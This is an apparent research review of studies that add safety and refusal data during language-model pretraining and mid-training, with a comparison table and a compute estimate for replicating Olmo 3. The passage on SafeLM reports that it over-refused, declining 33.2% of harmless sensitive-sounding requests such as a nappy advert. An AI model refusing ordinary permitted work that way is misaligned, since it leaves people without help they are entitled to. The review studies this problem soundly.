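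The gap between early and late reflections on the moral dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points in the larger ones. The difference in resistance to attacks stayed about the same. Results from small models may therefore carry over to larger ones better for refusal than for values, although two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

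If refusal depends more on recent data than values do, a released model could plausibly have learned to refuse in mid-training. But this study's late stage was unusually intense. On the annotated documents, the team computed the loss only on the reflections, as developers do for responses in fine-tuning. The stage also took about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the cooldown it replaced, mostly because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence.

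The safety results all come from fine-tuned models, so the study can't show whether any of the base checkpoints refused. The team came closest to testing this when it varied the share of safety prompts in fine-tuning from zero to 60%. Models with reflections were more robust than the others at every share, including zero. Their robustness at zero must come at least partly from pretraining, though the fine-tuning answers still expressed the values of the constitution. All the models became much more robust once fine-tuning included some safety prompts.

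Two smaller-scale variants are relevant to the question about instruction data. In one, short summaries of the documents replaced the reflections. This version resisted attacks slightly better than the ordinary model, even though the summaries contained no refusals or moral judgements. In the other, the model explained why it would refuse, and it was less robust than the version with ordinary reflections. Both effects are small and come from models that later had safety training, but they give some reason to doubt that refusals in the data are all that matters, or that adding more of them always helps.

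Minder and colleagues also tested the released SafeLM, which refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that it refused to help advertise nappies and refused to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. The SafeLM team's own test had not found this problem. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own conversations instead, the rate fell to 17.3%, about the same as for their own models. A large part of the excess therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining data.

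### From small experiments to released models

The table lists the safety experiments. *Beyond Safe Data* puts SafeLM's training at 600 billion tokens, while Minder and colleagues put it at about a trillion.

| Study | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Added safety data | Safety test on the base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining* | 1.7 billion | 600 billion to 1 trillion | Over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, plus refusal dialogues and moral articles | Yes, harmful completions |
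| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | The same kinds of data, from three starting points | Yes, harmful completions |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | A label after every segment, probably a few per cent of tokens | Yes, harmful completions |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 and 3 billion | 100 and 500 billion | Reflections, 0.55% of tokens in the larger run | No, only after fine-tuning |

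Three of the four studies found that safety data in pretraining made a base checkpoint safer before any fine-tuning. Since some of that data consisted of refusals, and the models learned to predict it like any other text, early data can probably create refusal. None of the studies counted refusals in a base model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Developers could produce refusal this way, but they may not have done so in Qwen, Gemma or Olmo 3. Refusal might also come from web text, which these experiments were not designed to rule out. Their ordinary models trained on recent web pages, which can include chatbot answers, and the ordinary SafeLM baseline also trained on synthetic textbooks.

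The doses were also large. In the late version of Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the reflections were equal to about 5% of the cooldown tokens, roughly 40 times the share of safety data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix, which was probably about 0.13%. An effect seen at 5% might be much weaker at 0.13%, or about as strong if it levels off at low doses. In that study's fine-tuning runs, most of the benefit came from the first 5% of safety prompts, which suggests that returns can diminish quickly. Nobody has published a similar measurement of how the effect changes with dose in mid-training.

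A small amount of refusal data could have more effect on a larger model. *Beyond Safe Data* tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned to classify harmful text much better from fine-tuning alone. A model with 30 billion parameters might need far fewer examples to learn to refuse than one with 1.7 billion. It might also learn more from human-written refusals on the web, so greater size does not favour either explanation.

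Adding such data is easy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text about AI to ordinary training mixes. This required no new algorithm or architecture, and the paper reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A developer could do the same without it showing in a model's design or benchmark scores.

To attribute a released model's refusals to its safety data, researchers would have to repeat that model's training without the data. Olmo 3 is the best candidate, because Ai2 has released both the stage-1 checkpoint and the mid-training mix. Someone could remove any examples that match the three Tülu 3 safety datasets, replace them with other chats of the same length, and run mid-training again. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At the speed Minder and colleagues report for their larger models, 415 trillion operations per second on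 each GPU, a 7-billion-parameter model would need

$$\frac{6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{11}}{(4.15 \times 10^{14}) \times 3600} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

That is less than half the 6,300 GPU-hours that one of their 3-billion-parameter models took. The released mid-training checkpoint could serve as the comparison, but a fresh run on the original mix would be safer because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.
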